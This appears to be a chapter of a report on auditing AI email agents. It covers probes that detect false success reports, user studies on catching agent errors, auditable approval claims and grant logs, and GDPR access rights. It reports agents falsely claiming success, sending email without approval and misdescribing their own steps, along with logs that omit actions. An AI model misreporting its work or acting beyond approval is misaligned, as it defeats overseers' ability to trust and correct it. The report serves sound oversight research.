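FaithDetector uses what an agent wrote, whereas Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for false reports in the model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They also define unfaithfulness more narrowly, counting a run as unfaithful if the agent failed to do the task as required but reported that it had succeeded.

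Their system takes one internal state, h, from each step of the task and combines them:

z = [h₁ ; m ; h_T]

Here h₁ is the state at the first step, when the model has just read the request, and h_T is the state at the last step, just before it writes its report. The middle part, m, is an average over the two or three steps before the last, with later steps counting for more. A simple classifier called a probe then turns z into a risk score between 0 and 1:

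risk = σ(w · z + b)

The function σ maps any number into that range. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from runs that people have labeled.

Xu and colleagues collected 3,210 runs from three small open models, and 940 of these ended in a false report of success. Some of the tasks were impossible because of broken tools or missing files. Given one false and one faithful run chosen at random, the probe scores the false one higher 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. AI judges that read the agents' output reached 83% to 84% at best. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which are far behind current models, so a newer judge might do as well as the probe.

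The probe can also run during the task. When the risk exceeds 0.5, MCAIR interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether its evidence supports its progress and whether it has used a substitute source that it needs to disclose. MCAIR repeats this check before the final report. Across six combinations of model and instructions, these checks lowered the rate of false reports by an average of 40.6 percentage points.

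Plain instructions also reduced false reports. Qwen3-8B falsely reported success in 80.9% of runs when the prompt told it not to give up. A prompt that asked it to report failures honestly cut this to 33.1%, and adding MCAIR cut it further to 9.8%. Providers could use such a prompt today at almost no cost.

Only a company that runs the model can read its internal states, so neither Ana nor a provider that rents a closed model can do so. It's also unclear how well the method would work on much larger models. MCAIR and FaithDetector would both have passed Ana's summary, because her agent did the task she gave it and correctly said so. Neither system is designed to detect extra actions such as the forwarding.

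### Do people catch errors when they can see the steps?

A provider could show Ana the steps and leave the checking to her. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser.

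In the first study, participants saw a list of the agent's steps with short summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the agent had added only two.

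A step list of this kind is also partly a summary, because the agent describes its own steps. In early research for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action shown in the screenshot. For Ana, the entry "sent reply" would be better evidence if it displayed the actual request to the mail service.

The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each display, so this ranking is only suggestive. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, as the forwarding of Ana's lease would in a flowchart.

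In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the ordinary step list with the checklist plus links to the relevant text and screenshots.

| | Ordinary step list | Checklist with linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

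The links seemed to save time but made almost no difference to accuracy. With so few participants, both results are compatible with no effect. The rise in misplaced confidence is only slightly clearer, but it is a serious concern for anyone designing a summary with links. The researchers had made the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark.

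Users seem to catch more of an agent's mistakes when there is a visible warning. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed a mistake when an automatic check failed and a comment explained why. When the faulty code passed the check, they fixed only 28 of 71 defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed.

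Seeing a failure didn't keep participants alert for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one faultless task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a bad experience on Monday may not make Ana much more careful by the following week, so each summary should carry its own warnings.

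*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) is the study closest to her situation. Participants drafted replies to messages such as emails, then compared them with an agent's replies. Many preferred the agent's version or thought both were good, even when the agent's revealed more private information, so harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% to 55.0%. Ana might therefore have approved the email to the agency if the agent had simply shown it to her. The screen would need to highlight that the email had her lease attached and was going to a new address.

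Some researchers conclude that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is the wrong approach. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a test in which 16 people could inspect and change a spreadsheet agent's work at each step. They found errors that, according to the paper, a later review would have missed. The argument is stronger for email, because Ana can't take back the lease once it has been sent. But if the agent asks about every step, she may start to approve requests by reflex. A sensible compromise would be for the agent to ask before sending an attachment or writing to a new address, and to list everything else in the summary.

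### Ana's summary, rewritten

Yang and colleagues recommend that each claim in a report name what it concerns, the record that supports it and anything that remains unchecked. They haven't tested whether such reports help readers. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) proposes a similar link between each claim, its evidence and the action behind it, in a form that others can inspect. With the entry numbers from Monday's log, Ana's summary could look like this:

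> 2 emails sent, 1 without your approval.

| Sent to | Subject | Attachment | Your approval | Mail service's response | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting agency (new address) | Fwd: Lease renewal | Current lease | None recorded | Accepted | 7 |
| Landlord | Re: Lease renewal | None | Entry 5 | Accepted | 6 |

> The agent also read the landlord's thread (entry 3), drafted a reply (entry 4) and archived the thread (entry 8). Whether either email arrived was not checked. The agent's explanation was, "Your landlord said the agency is handling the paperwork."

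A fixed program would fill in everything except the last line, so the agent couldn't omit the email to the agency from the list. The email without approval comes first because people respond to visible warnings. The explanation has its own label because it is the only part a model wrote.

The list would stay short even on a busy day, since an agent usually reads many more emails than it sends. For the emails it read, the program could give the number and link to the entries. If the agent claimed to have read all 60 emails but had opened only 40, the program could print "40 of 60 opened" next to the claim.

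Ana's phone could use inclusion proofs to confirm that entries 6 and 7 were in the log her saved checkpoint covers. Ideally the program would also run on her phone, in an app from another company, because a provider that ran the program could change what the program listed. The app would need the actual recipients and file names, which a log in Sharif's format leaves out.

### Gaps that the summary inherits

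If the harness had never logged the forwarding, the same program would report "1 email sent, with your approval", the link to the landlord's reply would work, and the inclusion proof would succeed. Ana would be as misinformed as she was by the agent's original summary, and possibly more confident, as the participants were when linked evidence accompanied a wrong answer. An invented approval would also appear in the summary with a working link.

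No program that reads only the log can find these faults. METR estimated the gaps in its transcripts by checking them against a message board that the OpenAI agents had shared. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small parts.

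Comparing the log with her Sent folder would do the same for Ana. She wouldn't need a sample, because there are only two emails from Monday.

According to the timeline Schneier quotes, Hugging Face also took the agent's logs from an outside computer the agent had used and matched them with logs from the company's own systems. Even so, its total of about 17,600 actions includes only those it was "able to recover".

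## What would settle a dispute over an email?

If Ana complains about the lease, her provider may reply that a person approves every email its agent sends. Comparing the log with other records can reveal a mismatch, but someone still has to decide what the mismatch proves. Zhao works through this problem with an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent reads and summarizes one folder of documents and emails documents from it. Zhao made up the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case shows how to reason from evidence but provides no measurements.

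### Making the claim checkable

Nobody could test the firm's claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, what counts as approval, or where to look for that approval. Zhao calls a claim auditable once it specifies a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who wrote each record, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies no policy, period, records, or rule.

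Zhao rewrites the firm's claim like this:

| Element | Entry for the firm |
|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3: a grant must cover each email with an attachment that goes outside the firm. The grant names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person approves it before the email goes out. |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses from March 1 to 31, 2026 |
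| Agent log | Written by the agent |
| Grant log | Written by the firm's authorization server |
| Delivery log | Written by the mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through |

The decision rule allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent broke the policy at least once. If the breach is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
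- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every email the claim covers, and that each one met the policy.
- **Undecidable:** anything else. The auditor then names the missing record.

Zhao advises auditors to agree on the rule with the firm before looking at the records, so that neither side can choose a rule to suit the findings.

The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It covers only emails with attachments, and it allows one approval for a batch of documents. Under this policy, Ana's reply to her landlord would need no approval, although it renews her lease. A firm could pass the test and still have sent many emails that nobody approved, so anyone relying on the verdict should read the policy too.

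### Five states of the evidence

If the auditor has only the agent's configuration, they can see that it includes an approval step but lets the agent email any address, even though the task involves only one outside lawyer. They can't tell whether the claim about March is true, because a configuration shows what an agent could do but doesn't record what it sent.

The auditor then gets all three logs and checks an email from March 4. The agent's log lists a grant for it. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a signed-in user, Alvarez, approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later and computed the same hash for the attachment. The three logs have different writers and they match, so this email met the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor must still match each of the month's other deliveries to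 a grant.

On March 6 the agent emailed an attachment to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log shows that Alvarez confirmed the email in the chat window but lists no grant. The grant log is complete for that period and contains no grant that covers the email. The email therefore broke the policy, which contradicts the claim about the whole month. Alvarez may well have wanted to send it, but nobody gave the kind of approval the policy requires.

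The agent's log entry for another email again lists no grant, and it lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The firm lost the grant log for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor can't tell whether a grant never existed or its record was lost, and so can't decide whether the email met the policy. Leaving such cases undecided could reward a firm for losing its logs. Zhao has the auditor report the loss as a separate failing, but leaves open who should bear the uncertainty.

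Finally, the auditor looks at an agent log that is signed, hash-chained and passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. The agent may have sent it by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The policy covers only the agent's emails, so the verdict on this one is undecidable until another record shows who sent it. Ana would have this problem with every email, because she and her agent share her account.

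### Why the agent's log can't support the claim

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone could never have supported the firm's claim. The proof depends on some assumptions:

- The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its log, but never records an action it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party can't alter their logs.
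- An approval that the authorization server records for a signed-in account really came from the account's holder.

Zhao calls a decision rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. In one possible version of March, the agent sends emails a and b, both with valid grants. In another, it also sends email c without a grant and leaves c out of its log.

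| | Emails sent | Agent's log | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | {a, b} | {a, b} | Yes |
| Second version | {a, b, c} | {a, b} | No |

The agent's log is {a, b} in both versions, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. That verdict can't be "supported", which is wrong in the second version, or "contradicted", which is wrong in the first, so it must be "undecidable". The same argument applies to a log of any length, even one with signatures and checkpoints, because for any month in which the claim is true, there is another possible month with the same log and one extra, unlogged email.

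Refuting the claim is much easier, because it covers every email and a single exception makes it false. The gateway's record and the agent's own entry show that the agent sent the March 6 email, and the complete grant log shows that no grant covered it. Together, these records prove that the email broke the policy, so the auditor can reject the claim even if most of the other records are missing.

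The first assumption is doubtful, since the *Hearsay* experiments showed that a harness can record things that never happened. Without it, the impossibility proof still holds, because the proof requires only that entries can be omitted, but the refutation is weaker. The gateway shows that the March 6 email came from the agent's account, but the auditor relies on the agent's own entry to rule out that a person sent it. A firm has little reason to invent evidence against itself, though a faulty harness might produce some by accident.

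The second assumption matters more to people outside the firm. The firm also owns the gateway and the authorization server, though other teams run them. That separation protects the records from the agent's team, but not from a management that wants all three logs to agree. None of the three logs is independent of the firm, so a "supported" verdict would be more useful to the firm's own auditors than to a client whose document the agent emailed.

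Zhao's proofs also show only what support requires, and meeting those requirements isn't always enough. For example, the firm would still have to make sure that no email could bypass the gateway. Zhao hasn't tested the method, but suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors still reach the right verdict.

### A click and a grant

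The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the harness recorded Alvarez's click, the records could be the same even if nobody had clicked. No sound rule can then establish from those records that a person approved every email.

A grant is better evidence because the person answers the authorization server directly, not through the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry such evidence. An agent would present three signed tokens to each service it uses. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A mail service could then check that it was dealing with an agent, whom the agent was acting for, and whether the request was within the agent's limits.

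South and colleagues suggest that a model translate a user's instruction into a precise rule, which the user reviews and ordinary software enforces. They don't think a model should enforce limits written in everyday language, because people and models can read a phrase like "private emails" differently. Ana might write "don't send my documents to strangers" and approve the rule "no attachments to addresses I have never written to". A mail service that enforced this rule would not have sent her lease to the agency.

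According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries a chain of delegation that others can verify cryptographically. OAuth, the standard commonly used to connect an app to a mailbox, assumes that a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from the person to one app. Without changes, an agent often reuses its user's token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user.

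Zhao takes the distinction between a click and a grant from an IETF draft on identity management for agents. In its July version, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, write that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent must tie each one to a grant from the authorization server. Under the draft, forwarding Ana's lease might work like this:

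1. The agent asks the authorization server for permission to send the email.
2. The server sends a notification to an app on Ana's phone.
3. Ana approves or refuses the request there.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token for the agent and logs the decision.
5. The mail service checks the token before it sends the email.

The draft doesn't require the grant to name the recipient or the attachment, but an existing IETF standard makes this possible. It lets an app request permission for one exact action, such as a payment of 123.50 euros to "Merchant A". An email version would name the agency's address and the hash of the lease. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) note in *Approve What, Exactly?*, European payment rules already tie a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code.

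An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and is developing it under a new name, but the July text has two gaps. It acknowledges that the method behind the phone notification doesn't fit approvals in the middle of a task very well. Kasselman and colleagues also require seven items in every audit log, including the tool and the requested action but not the recipient or the attachment. A log could meet this minimum by recording that the server allowed the agent to "send email".

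*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a fix for the second gap. A signed record would commit to the exact request before it goes out, and a second record would contain a hash of the request that the agent actually sent. This is an individual proposal that the working group hasn't adopted, but AI companies are taking some interest in it. One of its authors works at OpenAI, and *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic, adapts it to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

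Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten systems that developers use today to build and run agents, and found that none produces a signed approval record an outsider could verify.

### What the person understood

The grant log for March 4 shows that Alvarez approved a file with a particular hash. It doesn't show whether Alvarez opened the file, and nobody can recognize a document by its hash. According to Zhao's worksheet, even a complete set of records can't establish what Alvarez understood or intended. A log can store the exact text of the approval screen, as the Agent Flight Recorder does, but this shows only what the person could have read.

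*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask "Allow this action?" without any context, which leaves users more or less guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the action clear. Those prompts displayed computer commands, which are harder to interpret than an email, but a button that says only "Send email" would also leave out the attachment.

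Ana could also read a clear prompt carefully and still misjudge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose her agent asks to send the agency her lease on Monday, a copy of her passport on Tuesday and a bank statement on Wednesday. Each request looks normal for a lease renewal, but together the documents might let a dishonest recipient impersonate her. Three perfect grants would show that she approved each email, but not whether she had noticed how much she was giving away.

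### Approving each email or a batch

The firm's policy lets a person approve several documents for one recipient with a single grant that lists them. Zhao argues that asking people about every action may lead them to trust the agent's requests automatically, and that a grant for a defined batch is just as easy to check afterwards.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest test with ordinary users. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing a trip in public. One group had to approve each action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask"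 or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approved each action | Model screened actions first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Asking people to approve each action gave the most protection, but they still approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. In this group, 30 of 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions.

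The standing rules did worse mainly because people didn't decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison with the other groups is imperfect, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone after the random assignment. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of broad permissions like "may send email".

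A batch in Zhao's sense differs from a standing rule because it lists the actual emails. Yan didn't test batches, but one could have helped Ana. After reading the landlord's thread, the agent could have shown her both emails on one screen, including the lease and the agency's address. She would have made one decision instead of two, with the forwarding visible when she made it. With a list of forty emails, though, she might easily approve them all after reading the first five.

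Yan's participants supervised one short session, so the study can't show how people's attention changes over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 27.9% of the agents' work in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

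This looks like habituation, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly and can't rule out that the agents got better. The figures also don't apply to email, because approving an email takes seconds and rarely involves written comments. The general pattern probably does apply, and it may be stronger because the decision takes so little effort.

Providers should therefore be careful about what they infer from a long run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. If Ana approves fifty emails in a row, that is weak evidence that she wants the agent to stop asking.

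Itemized batches seem better than separate prompts for routine emails to people Ana already writes to. They interrupt her less, and each email would still have a grant that names it. A document going to a new address still needs its own prompt. South and colleagues similarly recommend using fixed rules for common cases and asking the user about rare or sensitive ones.

### Could Ana obtain these records?

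The firm in the case can ask its own departments for all three logs. Ana's position is much weaker.

| Evidence | The firm | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | P-7, version 3 | Whatever her provider promises and the settings she chose |
| Agent log | The firm already has it | What the app displays, or a signed copy if the provider offers one |
| Approvals | A grant log that names recipients and attachment hashes | One general permission from when she connected her mailbox, plus the harness's entries |
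| Delivery | The gateway's log | The letting agency's copy; the server log, if the mail company agrees to provide it |

The biggest difference is in the approvals. If Ana uses Gmail, she gives permission by choosing from Google's list, which includes "Send email on your behalf" and "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". None of the options limits the recipients or the attachments. Every attachment an agent sends through Gmail would therefore break the firm's policy, because the policy requires a more specific grant than Google offers.

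A fairer claim for Ana to test would be that she approved, in some form, every email her agent sent with an attachment on Monday. The result would depend on what the provider's log contains.

If the log lists the forwarding without an approval, Ana has a good case. The agency's copy confirms that the email went out, and the provider could defend its claim only by admitting that its log of approvals was incomplete. If she saved a checkpoint on Monday, the provider can't secretly add an approval later.

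If the log contains an approval that she says she never gave, the dispute is undecidable, because only the harness recorded her clicks.

If the log omits the email, the agency's copy proves that it came from her account, but the provider can answer that she sent it herself. The firm's fourth email raised the same problem. The email's header might point to the agent's software, and the mail company may know which application connected to her account at 10:14. Without evidence from one of these, she can't show that the agent sent it.

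An honest provider can also have trouble proving that a user approved an action, because users can be wrong about what they approved, as Matt Robb was at first about his keyboard sale. If Ana had approved the forwarding and forgotten, her provider could show her only its own log entry, and she would have no particular reason to believe it. A grant from her mail company that named the agency and the lease would clear the provider.

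## Who may see the log, and how is private correspondence protected?

Companies hold most of the records that could settle Ana's dispute, so she may need a legal right to see them. The records also contain messages from her landlord, who did not choose her provider and may not want it to keep them.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies and authorities identify risks, monitor the system after its release and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures or witnesses, and it gives users no right to read the log.

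In the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online text, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use a system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. A person who uses an agent privately is not a deployer, so Ana has no duty to keep logs.

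None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, though there is an exception for systems meant for public authorities.

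An assistant that only handles ordinary email is probably not high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* covers eight high-risk areas, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, but not everyday correspondence. A general agent such as Muse or Dots is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk if its provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

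Whether an agent is high-risk depends more on its purpose than on whether it uses email. If the letting agency used an agent to assess tenants' creditworthiness, that agent would normally be high-risk, and the agency would have to tell Ana about it once the rules apply. She still couldn't demand its log under Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Even a high-risk system's log might not show who approved an action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. This is a reasonable reading of Article 12's purpose, but the text of Article 12 doesn't mention approvals.

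Ana might get some help from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises most agents whose provider also makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does for Dots. The office can act on complaints, demand access to a system and order a company to keep data. But it can use these powers only if it suspects a breach of the AI Act, and it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. So the office could stop a provider from deleting Monday's log, but it might never show the log to Ana.

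### Two unfinished standards

Companies will probably rely on technical standards to meet Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the two most relevant: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-1, which connects that work to the AI Act.

On June 5, 2026, Smith reported that the first standard had reached its final draft and the second was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests but doesn't confirm publication this year. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1, is forecast to be published on May 30, 2027. Companies that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal.

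The European draft is written for authorities and companies. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from a log for an authority or provider to verify that the system worked within its intended purpose. If harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the log until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This rule would be useful after a lease leaked, since the leak may cause trouble months later, but only if the standard applied to Ana's assistant.

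The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A hash chain protects a much weaker property, so a company that advertises "log integrity" should say which it means.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, has separate sections on access for users, providers and third parties. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, explains that each company's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Third parties may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and later delete them. So Ana could find it hard to get her provider to send the log to an independent expert.

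### What Ana can request under the GDPR

If Ana lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to her than the AI Act. Article 15 lets her request a copy of her personal data from any organization that decides why and how to use it. The organization normally has one month to answer and can take two more for complex requests. She could ask her provider for the activity log, her mail company for the server log, and the letting agency for the email it received.

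Four rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2023 make this right fairly strong:

| Case | What the court decided | What it could mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| *Österreichische Post* | A company must normally name the actual recipients of someone's data if that person asks | The provider may have to name the letting agency |
| *CRIF* | A copy must reproduce the data faithfully, with extracts from documents or databases if the person needs them | A one-line description of Monday's log may not be enough |
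| *Pankki S* | A bank customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, but not normally which employees | She can ask whether the provider's staff opened her log |
| *FT v DW* | A patient could get a free first copy of his records to prepare a claim against his dentist | She doesn't have to hide that she wants evidence |

The European Commission has since proposed limits on requests that people make for purposes other than data protection, which could weaken the last of these.

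The provider can withhold parts of the log, such as private remarks in the landlord's email, if disclosing them would harm someone else's rights. If Ana uses the agent through her job, her employer will usually be responsible for the data, so she should ask her employer for the log instead.

The GDPR doesn't require a signed copy or proof that the copy is complete, so a company that answers honestly could still leave out the forwarding. If she doubts the answer, a data protection authority can investigate and demand access to the company's data and premises.

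Ana should also act quickly, because a company may delete a server log before it has to answer her request. Article 18 lets her ask an organization to keep data it no longer needs if she needs the data for a legal claim, but her request can't bring back anything the organization has already deleted.

### The closest US rules

The United States has no general federal law that gives consumers access to an AI agent's log. California's privacy law comes closest to the GDPR's right of access. It lets residents request the specific personal information that a larger business holds about them. The business has 45 days to answer and can extend that deadline once by another 45 days.

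The nearest US rule for tamper-evident correspondence is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which requires securities brokers to keep business communications for at least three years. They can store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a time-stamped audit trail that lets an examiner recreate a changed or deleted record. The rule serves regulators and covers only certain firms, so it wouldn't help Ana with a personal assistant. EU and US rules are most alike in employment, where California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

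The US Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents to outsiders without the consent of the sender or a recipient. It has other exceptions, including one for warrants. It is less clear whether the law protects an agent's log in the same way as a mailbox, since the provider keeps the log partly for its own purposes.

A court can also require a company to keep messages that a user expected it to delete. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs, including deleted conversations, for a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

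### The landlord's rights

Monday's full record contains the landlord's email as well as Ana's reply. The landlord has his own rights under the GDPR, including a right to have his data erased in some circumstances, such as when the provider no longer needs it. The provider can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if someone needs the data for a legal claim. So it could probably keep his email while Ana's dispute is open, but would have less reason to afterwards.

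The AI Act doesn't override these rights, because Article 2(7), as amended in 2026, leaves the GDPR and the EU's rules on confidential communications unaffected. A provider therefore can't cite the Act as a general reason to keep everyone's mail indefinitely. In California, the landlord would have a weaker claim, because the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person who asks, and the provider collected his email from Ana's mailbox.

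Removing a correspondent's email from a hash-chained entry would break the chain, so the usual solution is to store the text elsewhere and put only its hash in the log.

### Why the hash needs a salt

An ordinary hash can reveal a short message, because the same text always has the same hash. An outsider who knew that the landlord had asked about the lease could hash thousands of likely answers, such as "Yes, I'd like to renew", and look for a match. Email addresses and phone numbers are also easy to guess. A modern graphics card can compute billions of these hashes per second, so it can try every ten-digit phone number in seconds.

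A salt prevents this. It is a random value that the software adds to the message before hashing:

c = H(r || m)

Here m is the message, r is the salt and c is the hash that goes into the log. With a 32-byte salt, an outsider would have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values as well as the message. This is infeasible even if the only plausible messages are "yes" and "no".

Ana can later prove what the message was by revealing m and r, so that the checker can compute c again. The provider can't substitute another message, because it would have to find a different pair of message and salt with the same hash.

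Each message needs its own salt, or identical messages would have identical hashes. The salt also has to stay out of the log, because anyone with both could test guesses at the message against its hash. This differs from passwords, where websites often store the salt beside the hash. Ana's phone should receive the text and the salt when the harness writes the entry. Otherwise the provider could block her proof by refusing to hand them over.

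### Showing one email without the rest

The same method lets Ana disclose part of an entry. Suppose she wants to show a court that her agent sent the lease to the agency, but not the personal remarks in the forwarded thread. The harness has hashed the recipient, the text and the attachment separately, each with its own salt. Entry 7 contains these three hashes along with the time and the type of action. Ana then does the following:

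1. She gives the court entry 7 as it appears in the log.
2. She reveals the agency's address and the lease, with their salts. She keeps the text and its salt to herself.
3. The court's expert recomputes the two hashes and compares them with those in the entry.
4. The expert hashes the whole entry and uses an inclusion proof to connect it to Monday's signed checkpoint.

The expert learns that the log contained an entry with this address and this attachment, but not what the text said.

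The inclusion proof could reveal something about the next entry, because it contains L8, the hash of the entry about archiving the thread. That entry is short and predictable, so the expert could guess its contents and compare hashes. Adding a random value to every entry before hashing it prevents this.

Selective disclosure also lets each party withhold evidence that hurts its case. Ana could hide a sentence in which she told the agent to send the agency "whatever it needs", and the provider could reveal only the entries that favor it. The court can at least see from the hidden fields and the entry numbers that more exists, and can ask for it.

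### Erasing a message by destroying its key

Moving the text out of the log makes deletion possible, but copies may survive in backups. A provider can deal with this by encrypting each message and later destroying the key:

1. The harness creates a new key for the landlord's email and encrypts the email with it.
2. It puts a salted hash of the original text in the log.
3. It stores the encrypted email, which may end up in many backups, separately from the key and the salt.
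4. When the provider has to erase the email, it destroys every copy of the key and the salt, then logs the erasure as a new entry.

The encrypted copies still exist, but nobody can read them. The hash chain still verifies because the old entries haven't changed. The hash in step 2 should cover the original text as well as the encrypted version, because with AES-GCM, a common encryption method, a dishonest provider could prepare one encrypted file that decrypts to different messages under different keys.

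*aiAuthZ* keeps its chain intact in a similar way but describes a different kind of erasure. Its gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results with AES-256-GCM under a master key. When the retention period ends, it clears the encrypted contents and marks the rows as redacted. The paper calls this "crypto-erasure", which usually means destroying a key, but it doesn't describe destroying any. Someone with the master key could still read any encrypted contents left in an old backup. Destroying that key would make everyone's encrypted contents unreadable at once.

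According to the paper, the erased contents become unrecoverable. This may not hold for short messages, because the chain keeps a digest of the contents and the paper doesn't mention a salt, so someone with access to the rows might be able to confirm a guess. The gateway also issues receipts as QR codes, which carry a hash of the message's content. People can forward these receipts, and the gateway can't erase the copies.

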